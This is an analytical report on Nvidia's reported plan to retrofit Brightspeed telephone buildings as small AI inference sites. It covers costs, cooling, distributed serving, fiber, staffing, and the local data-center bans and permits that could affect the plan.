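Central offices already have smoke detection and fire-resistant construction. A company converting one would still need to seal every hole it made for pipes and cables, extend the alarms, and separate the new batteries from the telephone equipment. A mistake could lead to a fire that disrupts telephone service as well as the AI business. A 1988 fire in a telephone building in Hinsdale, Illinois, disrupted service to tens of thousands of customers, some of them for weeks.

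Liquid cooling adds the risk of leaks, which are a particular concern in buildings where nobody is on duty. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, has developed valves that monitor flow and leaks and can shut off the coolant, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Details Rack-Scale Engineering for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Remote sites would need something similar, and a drain to carry water away from the telephone equipment.

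The old building also has thick walls, few windows and locked doors. It would need better cameras, alarms and access controls, since a single rack is worth millions of dollars. Brightspeed already has trouble protecting remote property. Fierce Network reported that the company had about 762 copper thefts in 2025. Technicians for the telephone company and the AI operator would need separate access to their own equipment.

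### Testing before use

Before connecting the racks, workers would flush the pipes and check the water, because dirt or corrosion can block the narrow channels over the chips. They would then test the system with load banks, which are electric heaters that imitate the computers' power use and heat. Operators normally also cut the utility power to check that the backup works.

Installing the computers should take much less time than preparing the building. Hashrate Index reports that a Vera Rubin rack takes about two hours to assemble, compared with two days for the earlier design. The faster assembly makes little difference if the building still lacks switchgear.

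### Modules beside the building

A developer could avoid many of these problems by putting a factory-built module in the parking lot. The modules resemble large shipping containers and arrive with power equipment, cooling pipes and fire protection installed. They stand on a concrete pad, so the strength of the old floor and any asbestos in the building matter much less. Workers can prepare the site while a factory builds and tests the module.

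The telephone site would then provide mainly land, fiber and a grid connection. A module still needs a transformer and outdoor coolers, and some town-center sites may not have room for them. The module would also be visible new construction, which could weaken the plan's political advantage. None of the published accounts mentions modules. The most practical design may be to put the racks indoors and factory-built power and cooling units outside.

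### Whether work could begin in early 2027

The reported first-quarter date is for starting retrofits, which is much easier than finishing them. Surveys, design and the removal of unused equipment could begin by March if Brightspeed agreed to the plan and allowed access. The racks are already in production. Particle News' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance per Watt* reports that Nvidia expects to deliver them to customers in the second half of 2026. The earliest ones may go to buyers who ordered long ago.

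The main obstacle is getting electrical equipment. In recent years, US buyers have often waited many months, and sometimes more than a year, for transformers, switchgear and large generators. Nobody has reported whether Nvidia's suppliers have reserved any of this equipment for Brightspeed. A rough schedule for a building that needs one or two megawatts might allow six to twelve months for equipment and another three for installation and testing. If orders were placed in February 2027, the first racks would start running between November 2027 and May 2028. A building that already had adequate electrical equipment might be ready by summer 2027.

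Some conversions have been faster. Elon Musk's company xAI says it turned a disused factory in Memphis into a data center with 100,000 GPUs in 122 days in 2024. At that pace, a conversion begun on the date of Nvidia's written proposal would finish on 6 March 2027. But xAI had one large, empty building, an urgent need for the computing power itself, and enough money to bring in temporary gas turbines and rented cooling. Repeating that effort at dozens of small sites, some with live telephone equipment, would be slow and expensive. Still, Nvidia could reasonably show a first converted building within a year.

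### What conversion would cost

No account of the Brightspeed plan gives a cost per megawatt. For new US data centers, common estimates in 2025 were around $10 million to $12 million per megawatt of computing, not counting the computers. Power and cooling equipment usually makes up more than half of that, while land and the building's shell are perhaps a fifth. Reusing a telephone building therefore saves the developer only the cost of the land and shell, and removing asbestos, strengthening floors and working around live equipment could use up that saving.

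Small sites also lose economies of scale. HPE's cooling unit for the previous generation can serve eight racks, so a building with two racks would use only a quarter of its capacity. Smaller units exist, but every site would still need its own survey, controls, alarms and tests. A one-megawatt building could easily cost more per megawatt than a new campus.

That might not rule out the project, because the computers cost much more than preparing the building. Apollo's reported $40 billion deal for 5,000 racks implies about $8 million per rack, or $35 million per megawatt of computing, if the price covers nothing else. If preparing an old building cost $14 million per megawatt instead of $11 million, the total per megawatt would rise from $46 million to $49 million, or about 7 percent. A buyer with racks in a warehouse might pay the extra to get them running sooner.

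Zac Smith has warned about the running costs of old telecom buildings, whose aging equipment can need extra maintenance and replacement, according to TechRadar. Smith gives no figures, but the cost of extra electricity can be estimated. If an old building had a PUE of 1.5 and a new one 1.2, each megawatt of computing would need an extra 0.3 megawatts for cooling and other overhead. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost about $210,000 a year, which is small compared with $35 million of racks.

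Repairs may be a bigger expense, because a technician serving scattered telephone buildings may have to drive for hours to reach a broken machine instead of walking across a large campus. For next-day repairs to the previous generation, Lenovo Press recommends keeping spare computer trays on site equal to about 2 percent of the order. Two racks contain 36 such trays, so 2 percent is less than one tray, but each site would still need a whole spare or quick delivery from a regional store. Replacing the old building equipment at the start would reduce breakdowns but give up some of the savings that made the building attractive.

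## Running AI models across many small sites

A group of scattered telephone buildings could run many trained AI models about as well as one large data center. Most requests are independent, and software for spreading them over many sites already exists. Being close to customers, a large part of Nvidia's case for AI grids, would help little with most uses because it saves a few milliseconds on answers that often take seconds. Brightspeed's network is the bigger problem, because some regions depend on a single fiber route.

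### Why inference splits easily and training doesn't

The GPUs that train a model have to combine their changes to its parameters (its internal numbers) after every small step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits a second would take 160 seconds to carry that, while the calculations in a step usually take seconds, so the GPUs would be idle most of the time.

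Developers can make these exchanges smaller or less frequent, and some train models across several large campuses. Nvidia sells networking technology, Spectrum-XGS, for joining data centers hundreds of kilometers apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*. But dozens of two-rack buildings would still be poorly suited to training a large model.

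Inference doesn't change the parameters, so an operator can put a complete copy of the model at every site. A Rubin GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin platform, details Groq integration* (2026), so a 72-GPU rack has up to about 20.7 terabytes. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1 terabyte. Sending a new version to a site at 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes.

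Splitting one copy of a model across several buildings works much less well. The GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack can exchange 260 terabytes a second, according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026), about 20,000 times what a 100-gigabit link carries. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) tested a system that divides a model among distant servers. Placing the pieces better cut average response times by more than 60 percent, but sending the data for one token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) between two clusters took about 0.12 seconds. At one transfer per token, an answer would be limited to about eight tokens a second, which is tolerable in a chat but far too slow for software agents that write thousands of tokens.

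### One request from start to finish

Many of Brightspeed's buildings are in small and mid-sized cities. 财联社's *中期选举后，英伟达盯上电信老机房* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, lists Killeen, Texas; Mansfield, Ohio; and Dothan, Alabama as examples. It is unclear from the summary whether Nvidia would convert any buildings there.

The chatbot's app first looks up the internet address of the service's nearest entry point. Software there checks who the user is and which models they may use. The version sold by Traefik Labs also screens each prompt against safety rules.

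The software then chooses a site. Nvidia's *AI Grid Control Plane Design* divides this job among several programs. An orchestrator tracks which sites are working and have room, and a load balancer spreads requests among them. A router examines the prompt and can send a simple question to a smaller, cheaper model. The software also favors machines that already hold the earlier part of a conversation.

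At the chosen site, the GPUs first process the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. They save intermediate results in memory, in a key-value (KV) cache, so that they don't have to process the same text again. They then generate the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode, and each token is sent to the user as it appears. Prefill mainly requires a lot of arithmetic, while decode depends more on fast memory because the GPUs have to reread the model's active parameters for every token (aicentral, 2026, *The Inference Stack*).

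When a user asks a follow-up question, the app normally sends the conversation again. If the request returns to the same machines, they can reuse the stored context and process only the new text. In *SkyLB*, a study of distributing AI work across regions, Xia, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that two requests from the same user shared 2.5 to 7.6 times as much opening text as requests from different users. The simplest good policy is therefore to keep each conversation at one site while that site has room.

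### What happens when a site fails

Each site sends regular signals to the orchestrator. If the signals stop, the orchestrator marks the site as down and starts the model elsewhere if necessary. The entry point sends new requests to other sites. Traefik Labs runs its entry point in several regions, so losing one region doesn't disconnect the whole network. Its software rejects a restricted request if no other site is approved to handle it.

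If a site failed while answering a user, the user would probably notice a pause. The site's stored context would be lost, so another site would have to process the conversation again before continuing. This may take under a second for a short chat, but could take much longer for an agent working with hundreds of pages of text.

Rerouting only works if the other sites have spare capacity. If ten equal sites share a full load and one fails, the other nine each have to take on 11 percent more work. If one broken cable disconnects three sites, the remaining seven each have to take on 43 percent more. The operator of a single large campus, by contrast, would need a second campus to survive a complete failure of the first.

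### How much nearness helps

Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a signal takes about one millisecond to cover 100 kilometers and return. Killeen is about 200 kilometers from Dallas, Mansfield about 100 from Columbus and Dothan about 300 from Atlanta. Serving these towns locally instead of from those cities would save 1 to 3 milliseconds if the fiber ran straight, or perhaps twice that on real routes, which bend and pass through more equipment.

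Even this small saving might benefit only Brightspeed's own customers. Internet providers usually exchange traffic in large cities, so data from a phone on another company's network in Killeen might travel through Dallas before reaching a Brightspeed building in Killeen.

Large models take much longer than this to respond. Xia and colleagues put prefill at about 300 milliseconds for a small model on a modest GPU with a 512-token prompt, and note that full answers often take seconds or tens of seconds. The table shows how much difference 1,000 kilometers of fiber would make. The limits for voice, shopping and advertisements come from Nvidia, and the avatar's response time comes from Meta, as reported by EconoTimes. The agent task is an invented example with 200 calls to a model.

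| Use | Time limit or response time | Share taken by 10 ms of travel |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour agent task | 3,600,000 ms | 0.06% (10 ms on each of 200 calls) |
| Video avatar's first response | 870 ms | 1% |
| Voice conversation | 500 ms | 2% |
| Prefill of a short text prompt | 300 ms | 3% |
| Shopping recommendation | 200 ms | 5% |
| Advertisement drawn into live video | 16 ms per frame | 63% |

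Long agent tasks hardly benefit from running close to the user. Voice benefits a little, because a shorter network trip leaves more of the half-second limit for detecting that the speaker has stopped, turning sound into tokens, waiting for a free GPU and producing the first token of the reply. Cutting the wait for a GPU would often help more.

Live video has the strictest deadlines, but a large model often doesn't have to meet them. In Nvidia's design for inserting advertisements, the system examines the scene every few seconds, and much simpler code draws each frame. Interactive video that a model generates as the viewer watches is a better case for small sites. Atri reports in *NVIDIA, Telecom Leaders Build AI Grids to Optimize Inference on Distributed Networks* that the startup Decart kept network delay below 12 milliseconds by running its video model on telecom sites. But light can travel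 through 1,200 kilometers of fiber and back in 12 milliseconds, so a data center in a nearby city could often match that delay.

Nearby computers could support robots, but a robot's most urgent decisions can't depend on a network connection. In an October 2026 demonstration by Nvidia and the company Agile Robots, computers on the robots handled immediate perception and movement. A nearby site coordinated several robots and fine-tuned their models, while a central data center was available for larger training jobs.

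Saving bandwidth may be a better reason to process video locally. Nvidia estimates that sending video from 1,000 high-resolution cameras to a central site takes tens of gigabits a second. Processing it nearby could reduce the long-distance traffic to a few gigabits a second. Nvidia also says that ten minutes of video from Decart's model contains 825,000 times as much data as a session with a text model. At 5.5 megabits a second, the video comes to about 410 megabytes, so the text session would be only 500 bytes, or less than 100 words. With a more typical chat, the ratio would still be in the tens of thousands.

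Measurements on real telecom networks are scarce. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) compared small local computers and a nearby server with OpenAI's GPT-4o in the cloud, but it used artificial network delays to test how text reaches the user. Telephone companies also promoted earlier kinds of edge computing as being close to users, and RCR Wireless' *Nvidia and global telcos are building "AI grids"* (2026) cautions that AI grids could join the "graveyard" of such ideas.

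### What it costs to divide capacity

A large group of machines needs proportionally less spare capacity than a small one, because random peaks in some users' demand coincide with lulls in others'. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress typically varies by about the square root of its average. A common rule is to provide spare capacity equal to that square root:

capacity = load + √load

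A pooled load of 100 units then needs 110 units of capacity. If that load is split evenly across ten sites, each site needs 13.2 units, for a total of 132. With 25 sites, the total rises to 150. An operator that wants shorter waits would add a multiple of the square root, but more sites would still need more total capacity.

A unit here means the capacity to handle one request at a time, and a Vera Rubin rack can handle many at once. Suppose each rack handles 1,000, and 30 sites with two racks each have an average load of 1,500 requests per site. Under the square-root rule, each site needs only 39 units of spare capacity, or 2.6 percent of its average load, so two large racks are already a good-sized pool if random variation is the only concern.

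Real demand is harder to even out, because people tend to use AI at the same times of day. Xia and colleagues examined a record of chatbot use in five world regions. Load within a single region varied by a factor of 2.9 to 33 over the day, but the combined load varied by a factor of only 1.29. Buying enough machines for the combined peak would cost 40.5 percent less than buying enough for each region's own peak.

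Brightspeed's operator couldn't expect that much from combining demand across its own towns, since nearly all of the company's territory lies in the Eastern and Central time zones. Midday in North Carolina is late morning in Texas, so the towns' busy hours mostly overlap. The operator could do better by selling capacity to a company with customers worldwide, which could send work to Killeen or Dothan whenever their racks were free.

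Small sites also waste capacity because racks come in whole units. A site with enough work for 1.3 racks has to buy two or send the extra work elsewhere. Serving different models to different customers divides the capacity further, since each model needs its own share of memory and processors. In a four-site Comcast test of a small voice model, splitting the work across sites reduced costs, but the central cluster used for comparison had to run below capacity to compensate for network delays.

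### How sites can share requests

An operator can recover most of the loss by letting busy sites send requests to quieter ones. Suppose the ten sites with 10 units of load each have 11 units of capacity instead of 13.2. When one site receives 13 requests at once, it keeps 11 and forwards two. As long as the other sites have room, the group needs about 110 units in total, the same as one large site, plus a little extra for imperfect coordination.

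Xia and colleagues built a system in which each region has its own load balancer. The load balancer uses local machines whenever one is free. If they are all full, it forwards the request to a region that has room and a short queue, preferring one that has already processed similar text. The load balancers exchange short status messages, so no central computer has to approve each request.

The system completed 1.12 to 2.06 times as much work as existing load balancers and cut serving costs by 25 percent compared with keeping every request in its own region. The test was small, with at most 12 GPUs running an 8-billion-parameter model across the United States, Europe and Asia. Forwarding a request between those regions can add 200 milliseconds, while Brightspeed's towns are close enough that it would add perhaps 10 to 40. If users don't mind that delay, the operator gains little by placing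 computers near them, but it can pool capacity across the whole network.

Sending the text itself needs very little bandwidth. Even if a site produced a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, the output would be only 32 megabits a second. A hundred incoming requests a second, of 100,000 tokens each, would add 320 megabits a second. A network that serves 5,000 homes, each using about 3 megabits a second at busy times, already carries about 15 gigabits a second.

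Moving stored context takes far more bandwidth, because the KV cache for a long prompt can reach tens of gigabytes. Sending 20 gigabytes takes 16 seconds at 10 gigabits a second, so processing the text again at the new site is often faster. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how quickly different models produce this data. Eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, from an earlier generation, produced about 60 gigabits a second running a model with conventional "dense" attention, which stores details of every earlier token in every layer. Newer hybrid models do this in only some of their layers, and one produced less than 5 gigabits a second.

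The researchers calculated that 512 H200 GPUs would need 3.8 terabits a second to send all of their context to another data center with the dense model, and 170 gigabits with the most compact hybrid. At the same rate per GPU, the 144 GPUs in two racks would need about 1,070 and 48 gigabits, though Rubin GPUs are faster than the H200 and could produce more data. A building with an ordinary 10-gigabit connection could exchange requests with other sites, but it couldn't routinely exchange their stored context.

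Moving some context could still be worthwhile. *KVCompass* (2026) estimates that about 17 percent of the reuse of shared opening text crosses regions. Those passages tend to be long and popular, so processing them again takes especially heavy computation. Ray, Feamster and Jiang (2026), in *An Internet for the KV Cache*, propose storing reusable context in many places and distributing it much as web companies distribute popular videos. The paper sets out a vision, not a working national network. An operator of Brightspeed's buildings could start more simply, by keeping existing conversations in place and forwarding mostly new ones.

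### Nvidia's AI grid design

In its reference design for AI grids, a blueprint for telecom companies and equipment makers, Nvidia calls for a fast network between the sites, software that assigns each job to a site, and a common setup so that applications work the same way at each one. According to Nvidia's *AI Grid Software Reference Design*, a telecom company can rent the system to several customers at once and charge them by the token.

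Nvidia's *AI Grid Hardware Reference Design* uses much smaller machines than the reported Brightspeed plan. Its inference servers have up to eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, and each rack stays below 15 or 25 kilowatts. Larger B300 systems are available for training. Each site has one network for users and storage and a faster one for traffic between GPUs. The design doesn't include the Vera Rubin NVL72, which can draw 227 kilowatts, at least nine times as much as one of these racks.

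The smaller racks would suit many telephone buildings better. A building with 300 kilowatts to spare could not run one NVL72 at full power, but at a PUE of 1.5 it could run eight 25-kilowatt racks. Some of these racks could use air cooling. They would work well for voice, video analysis and small language models, but would run the largest models poorly or not at all. By choosing Vera Rubin, Nvidia appears to be aiming for the same customers that rent space on large campuses, who care more about available megawatts than about the building's distance from users.

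Zac Smith said Anthropic and other companies were looking for old buildings with 5 to 10 megawatts of spare power, according to 财联社. At a PUE of 1.5, that would run 14 to 29 Vera Rubin racks in each building. If Brightspeed's sites resemble Ziply's, very few could supply that much power without an upgrade.

### Where Groq's chips would fit

财联社 also identifies the Groq technology that Nvidia might add as the LPX, a rack of 256 chips that speeds up decode. Each chip has only 500 megabytes of memory, but that memory is on the chip itself and is very fast. aicentral puts its speed at 150 terabytes a second, nearly seven times that of a Rubin GPU's memory, while Computer Weekly puts it at up to 250 terabytes a second.

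All 256 chips together have 128 gigabytes of this memory, too little for a trillion-parameter model, so Nvidia uses the LPX alongside Rubin GPUs. The GPUs handle attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier text, and the Groq chips handle much of the rest. Both kinds of chip work on every token. Nvidia advertises a speed of 500 tokens a second for very large models, or 2 milliseconds per token, so both racks have to be in the same building.

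A site with Groq chips would therefore need at least two racks. If Brightspeed's buildings have as little spare power as Ziply's, only the largest could run them. Supply should be less of a problem, because Nvidia put the LPX into full production in August 2026 (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*).

Faster chips make being nearby matter slightly more. Nvidia cites a benchmark in which the system generated 3,400 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes about 0.15 seconds, and 10 milliseconds of network travel would equal 7 percent of that time. Few people would notice 10 milliseconds, but an agent that makes thousands of short calls in a row might finish a little sooner if the data center were closer.

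### Long-distance fiber and isolated towns

Nvidia is also working with Zayo, which builds and leases fiber networks. Zayo is adding more than 8,000 miles of long-distance fiber to connect AI data centers. About 3,000 miles are on six new routes, and the rest adds capacity along existing ones, according to Data Center Frontier. The new routes run between Las Vegas and Reno, Denver and Chicago, Dallas and Austin, Columbus and Indianapolis, Atlanta and Ashburn in Virginia, and Omaha and Chicago.

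Some of this fiber would pass fairly near some Brightspeed towns. Killeen is about 20 miles from the main highway between Dallas and Austin, and Mansfield is about 60 miles from Columbus. But the nearest city to Dothan on Zayo's list of new routes is Atlanta, 180 miles away. No report connects Zayo's project with the Brightspeed proposal.

Long-distance cables pass many towns without connecting to them, because carriers usually connect customers only at certain points, such as the huts that amplify the signal. Zayo's recent 622-mile route from Umatilla, Oregon, to Reno has 13 such huts, or roughly one every 45 miles. Even in a town near one of these cables, someone would have to provide the "middle mile", the line between the town's local network and the long-distance routes.

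Brightspeed is weakest in the middle mile. Doug Dawson, who writes POTs and PANs, says that many of its markets are isolated and that one cut in a middle-mile route can disconnect a whole region. He also reports that customers complain of long waits for technicians and outages lasting several days. His account deserves some weight because he advises telecom companies and says technicians have told him about the neglected networks, but he doesn't say how many markets are isolated or which buildings are at risk.

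An occasional cable cut would be expensive but bearable for an AI operator. A rack that costs $8 million and lasts five years costs about $4,400 a day, whether or not it is working, so a three-day outage at a two-rack site would waste about $26,000. Spare capacity elsewhere would cost more, especially if several sites share the same vulnerable cable. Customers that demand very reliable service might refuse to use such sites.

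The remedy is a second cable on a different path, so one digging accident can't cut both. Rural fiber often costs tens of thousands of dollars a mile to build. At $60,000 a mile, a 30-mile backup route would cost $1.8 million, which is easier to justify for 20 racks than for two. Brightspeed might be able to lease fiber from another company for less, but this would only protect against such accidents if the two companies' cables don't share poles or a trench.

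### Staff, spare parts and security

Keeping one technician on duty around the clock takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness, so 30 sites would need about 150. An operator would almost certainly leave most of the buildings unstaffed and send technicians from regional bases.

The new racks make this easier. Their computer trays have no internal cables or hoses, and Nvidia says workers can assemble one in five minutes instead of nearly two hours, according to The Decoder. Replacing a tray should also be quick. But if every rack needed one visit a month, 30 two-rack sites would still need about three visits every working day. The operator could reduce urgent trips by leaving a broken tray switched off until the next scheduled visit, though this would leave some capacity idle.

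A large campus can stock several pumps, power supplies and network switches and use them wherever something fails. A small site would have few spare parts, and they may not include the one that failed. Brightspeed's technicians could help with power and fiber faults, but they would need training to work on liquid-cooled computers. Customers also already complain about how long the technicians take to arrive.

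Each building would hold a complete copy of a customer's model as well as valuable equipment. Anyone who stole an unencrypted copy could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Encryption, tamper alarms and automatic erasure reduce this risk, but the operator would have to maintain them at every site. An AI company might therefore keep its most capable models on guarded campuses and use the telephone buildings for smaller models, or for open-weight models that anyone can already download.

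## Local bans, permits and telephone-service duties

Most of the limits voters approved in November 2026 would not stop a retrofit of the size Nvidia's estimate implies, because the most common ones apply only to data centers of 25 megawatts or more. But many towns, especially in North Carolina, have paused data centers of every size. A retrofit would also need local permits, and a telephone building comes with legal duties to customers and rival companies that an ordinary warehouse doesn't.

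### What voters decided on 3 November

According to Ashraf, Nvidia wanted to deploy its chips faster and avoid growing local resistance to new construction. The day before Nvidia's written proposal, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects.

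Other counts differ because trackers include different measures. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a full-year count by the election site Ballotpedia of at least 50 measures, with 46 of the 47 decided results favoring limits. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates what the measures do by describing all the successful ones as bans or halts, when many only cap a site's power use or require a public vote.

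Brightspeed operates in five of the ten states: Illinois, Kansas, New Jersey, Ohio and Wisconsin. Ohio had 20 of the measures, including outright bans in the cities of Urbana and Hubbard that won 76 and 77 percent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

Only about 266,000 people voted on these measures, according to *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, an analysis by Slade, Stockton and colleagues from an advocacy outlet. Many of those voters lived in towns where opponents had already organized. However, national polls also show opposition. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier.

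The governors' races may matter more to Nvidia than the local measures. Democrats won in three Brightspeed states, Texas, Georgia and Ohio, after campaigning for tougher oversight, Thornton and Ford report in *US midterms*. Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants an immediate moratorium on data center projects until the state has more thorough rules. She takes office in January 2027, the quarter when Nvidia hoped to start work.

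### Whether 300 bans have delayed only three projects

Tom's Hardware played down the existing restrictions in its Brightspeed article, saying that more than 300 bans had delayed only three existing projects. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, and Tom's Hardware had covered it in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026).

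SemiAnalysis compared each restriction with the records of thousands of projects. Areas with moratoriums had about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers, and the firm judged that three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, would probably be delayed. The claim is therefore a fair summary of a forecast, though the forecast covers only planned projects. The audit also predates the election and leaves out an important pause in Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental agency not to issue permits for data center projects.

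The total of 300 is plausible, although it depends on what a tracker counts. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) gives a similar number since 2023, the vast majority from 2026. The National League of Cities counted only 76 local governments that had adopted or attempted restrictions, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*, but the League's tracker is not exhaustive.

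Nvidia's retrofits would be more exposed to moratoriums than the large projects in the audit. Moratoriums rarely delay large projects because they usually freeze new applications and leave earlier approvals alone. Some developers had their permits before the town acted, and others had land outside the town's limits. Nvidia's retrofits would be new applications, mostly inside towns. The audit may also understate the effect of bans because it can't include projects that developers never proposed because of them.

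### Which definitions would catch a retrofit

Whether a local rule would apply to a 7.7-megawatt building, the average in Nvidia's estimate, depends on how the rule defines a data center.

| Rule | What it restricts | Effect on a 7.7-megawatt retrofit |
|---|---|---|
| Typical Midwestern ballot measure | Data centers above a set electrical demand, usually 25 megawatts | None |
| Kansas ballot measure | Data centers using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, for ten years | Almost certainly none |
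| Bans in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio | Data centers in general | Probably blocked, if the city classes the AI servers as a data center |
| Most North Carolina moratoriums | New applications for data centers of any size | Blocked if the work needs zoning approval, unclear if it needs only building permits |
| Texas permit pause | State environmental permits for data center projects | Could block new diesel generators |
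| Draft rules in Moore County, Tennessee | Sites outside heavy industrial zones or within 500 feet of homes and schools | Most town-center buildings would fail |

Limits on electrical demand suit Nvidia's plan well. Voters set them to keep out giant campuses, and a developer can stay below a 25-megawatt limit by dividing its machines among several towns. Critics quoted by National Law Review consider such limits arbitrary and hard to measure, but a 7.7-megawatt building would be far below them by any reasonable measure.

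The Kansas limit described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is also easy for small sites to meet. Evaporating a liter of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 7.7-megawatt building that ran at full power and shed all its heat this way would evaporate roughly 73,000 gallons a day. Dry coolers would use almost no water.

A test based on floor area would be much worse for Nvidia. The South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) cites an industry definition of a very large data center that includes at least 10,000 square feet, 100 megawatts of power and 5,000 servers. A town rule that copied only the floor-area requirement would cover every Brightspeed building whose size is known from sales listings, even if only one room held AI servers.

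North Carolina is the hardest state for the proposal. WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026) reports that 56 other municipalities in the state already had moratoriums when Mooresville adopted its own. Most of those listed in *Holly Springs joins list enacting data center moratoriums* (apdillon, 2026), from an opinionated local newsletter, cover all data centers and data processing facilities. The moratoriums stop officials from accepting or approving development applications for data centers, including rezonings, special-use permits and site plans, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. If Brightspeed needed only an electrical permit to rewire a room, it could argue that it hadn't applied for a data center development, though a town attorney might disagree.

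Many of these pauses are short. Fayetteville, which is in Brightspeed's territory, adopted a 120-day pause in May 2026 that would have ended by late September unless extended. But towns use the time to write permanent rules, which may be stricter. A planning commission developed the Moore County ideas, reported in Thunder 1320's *Moore County considers zoning, water and noise limits for data centers*, during a two-year moratorium.

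The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) argues that a permanent ban on a lawful land use would almost certainly fail in court, and that some local bodies lack the power to impose even a temporary one. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, dropped a proposed ban after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they had no authority to impose it, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). A developer planning a billion-dollar campus might challenge a ban in court, but for a building with two racks it would be easier to choose another town.

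### Approvals for a retrofit and for a new site

Zoning is the largest uncertainty in getting a retrofit approved. A town's zoning code lists the uses that each district allows "by right", meaning without a special vote. Many codes treat a telephone exchange as a utility building and allow it close to homes, but AI servers rented to outside customers may not count as the same use. *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges, 2026) reports that counties in North Carolina, Michigan and Virginia, among others, have stopped allowing data centers by right and now require special permits, with noise studies and public hearings.

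Brightspeed could point out that its buildings have always housed equipment that processes and switches data. The model building code that most US states follow offers some support, because it has long put telephone exchanges and electronic data processing in the same "business" category. A building inspector might therefore see no change of occupancy, while the zoning office sees a new use. Ohio law exempts public utilities from township zoning, but only for land they use in their own business, so an AI tenant probably couldn't rely on the exemption.

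| Approval | Retrofit | New campus |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Possibly none, otherwise a special-use permit or rezoning | Usually a rezoning or special-use permit, plus a site plan |
| Construction | Building, electrical, plumbing and mechanical permits | The same permits for every building, plus roads and drainage |
| Air pollution | A minor permit or an exemption for backup generators | Often a major permit, especially with on-site power plants |
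| Noise | Local limits, with neighbors close by | Local limits, often with more distance from homes |
| Water and land | Perhaps a larger water connection | New water supply, stormwater permits and sometimes wetland permits |
| Electricity | The local utility's consent | The utility's consent, a grid study and often new transmission lines |

Air-permit requirements for backup generators depend on a site's size. At the federal emission limit for large emergency diesels, enough generators to back up 7.7 megawatts would emit about 27 tons of smog-forming gases in 500 hours, the yearly running time regulators have traditionally assumed. That is well below the 100 tons a year at which a site usually becomes a "major source" with much stricter permit requirements. Enough generators to back up a one-gigawatt campus would emit about 3,500 tons under the same assumptions. An operator could avoid the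 permit question in some buildings by leaving the AI servers without generators.

A single retrofit needs fewer approvals than a new campus, but a network of retrofits could need more permits in total because each town has its own officials, forms and hearing dates. Routine building permits often take weeks, while a special-use permit with hearings can take several months, so work in the first quarter of 2027 is realistic mainly in towns that allow the servers by right.

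### What residents could object to

Opponents of data centers in North Carolina most often cite electricity demand, water use, noise and the effect on nearby neighborhoods. For a telephone building in a town center, noise is likely to be the biggest problem, because outdoor coolers run day and night and a diesel generator needs regular test runs.

Distance usually protects the neighbors of a rural campus from noise. The Moore County commissioners discussed a limit of 60 decibels, measured 500 feet from the site. Sound from a single machine falls by about 20 decibels with each tenfold increase in distance, so a machine that just meets the limit could produce about 80 decibels at 50 feet, roughly as loud as a vacuum cleaner. Town-center sites would need quieter equipment or sound walls, and a sensible rule would measure noise at the nearest home.

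Residents also worry that they will pay for the electrical upgrades. The evidence on bills is mixed, partly because prices also rise for other reasons, such as fuel costs and storm repairs. A white paper from the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, cited in apdillon's newsletter, found no consistent link between growing demand and higher rates across states. That doesn't show what would happen in one town, where a new transformer might serve a single AI tenant. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), an advocacy guide for local officials, says that promised economic benefits rarely materialize. An unstaffed telephone building would create very few permanent jobs.

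Supporters can reply that small sites avoid most of what people dislike about data center campuses, because they take no farmland, need no new transmission lines and reuse existing buildings. Small data centers have also existed for decades without much protest. A search of Charlotte's tax records found a million square feet of server rooms, computer closets and data centers, according to WHQR's *Charlotte City Council to host public meeting on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026).

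Small sites might also pay more tax relative to their size. Texas exempts qualifying data center equipment from its 6.25 percent state sales tax if the project invests at least $200 million over five years and creates at least 20 jobs (Saxena, 2026, *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States*). An unstaffed building would probably fail the jobs requirement. The tax on 22 racks at $8 million each would be about $11 million.

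Still, a small data center on an existing telecom site can provoke strong opposition. American Towers, which owns sites for wireless antennas, asked Charlotte to rezone part of its land near a nature preserve so that it could add a small data center. Residents and council members opposed the project, and the city later adopted a 150-day moratorium on all new data centers. Unlike Nvidia's plan, the project needed a rezoning and would have expanded the site.

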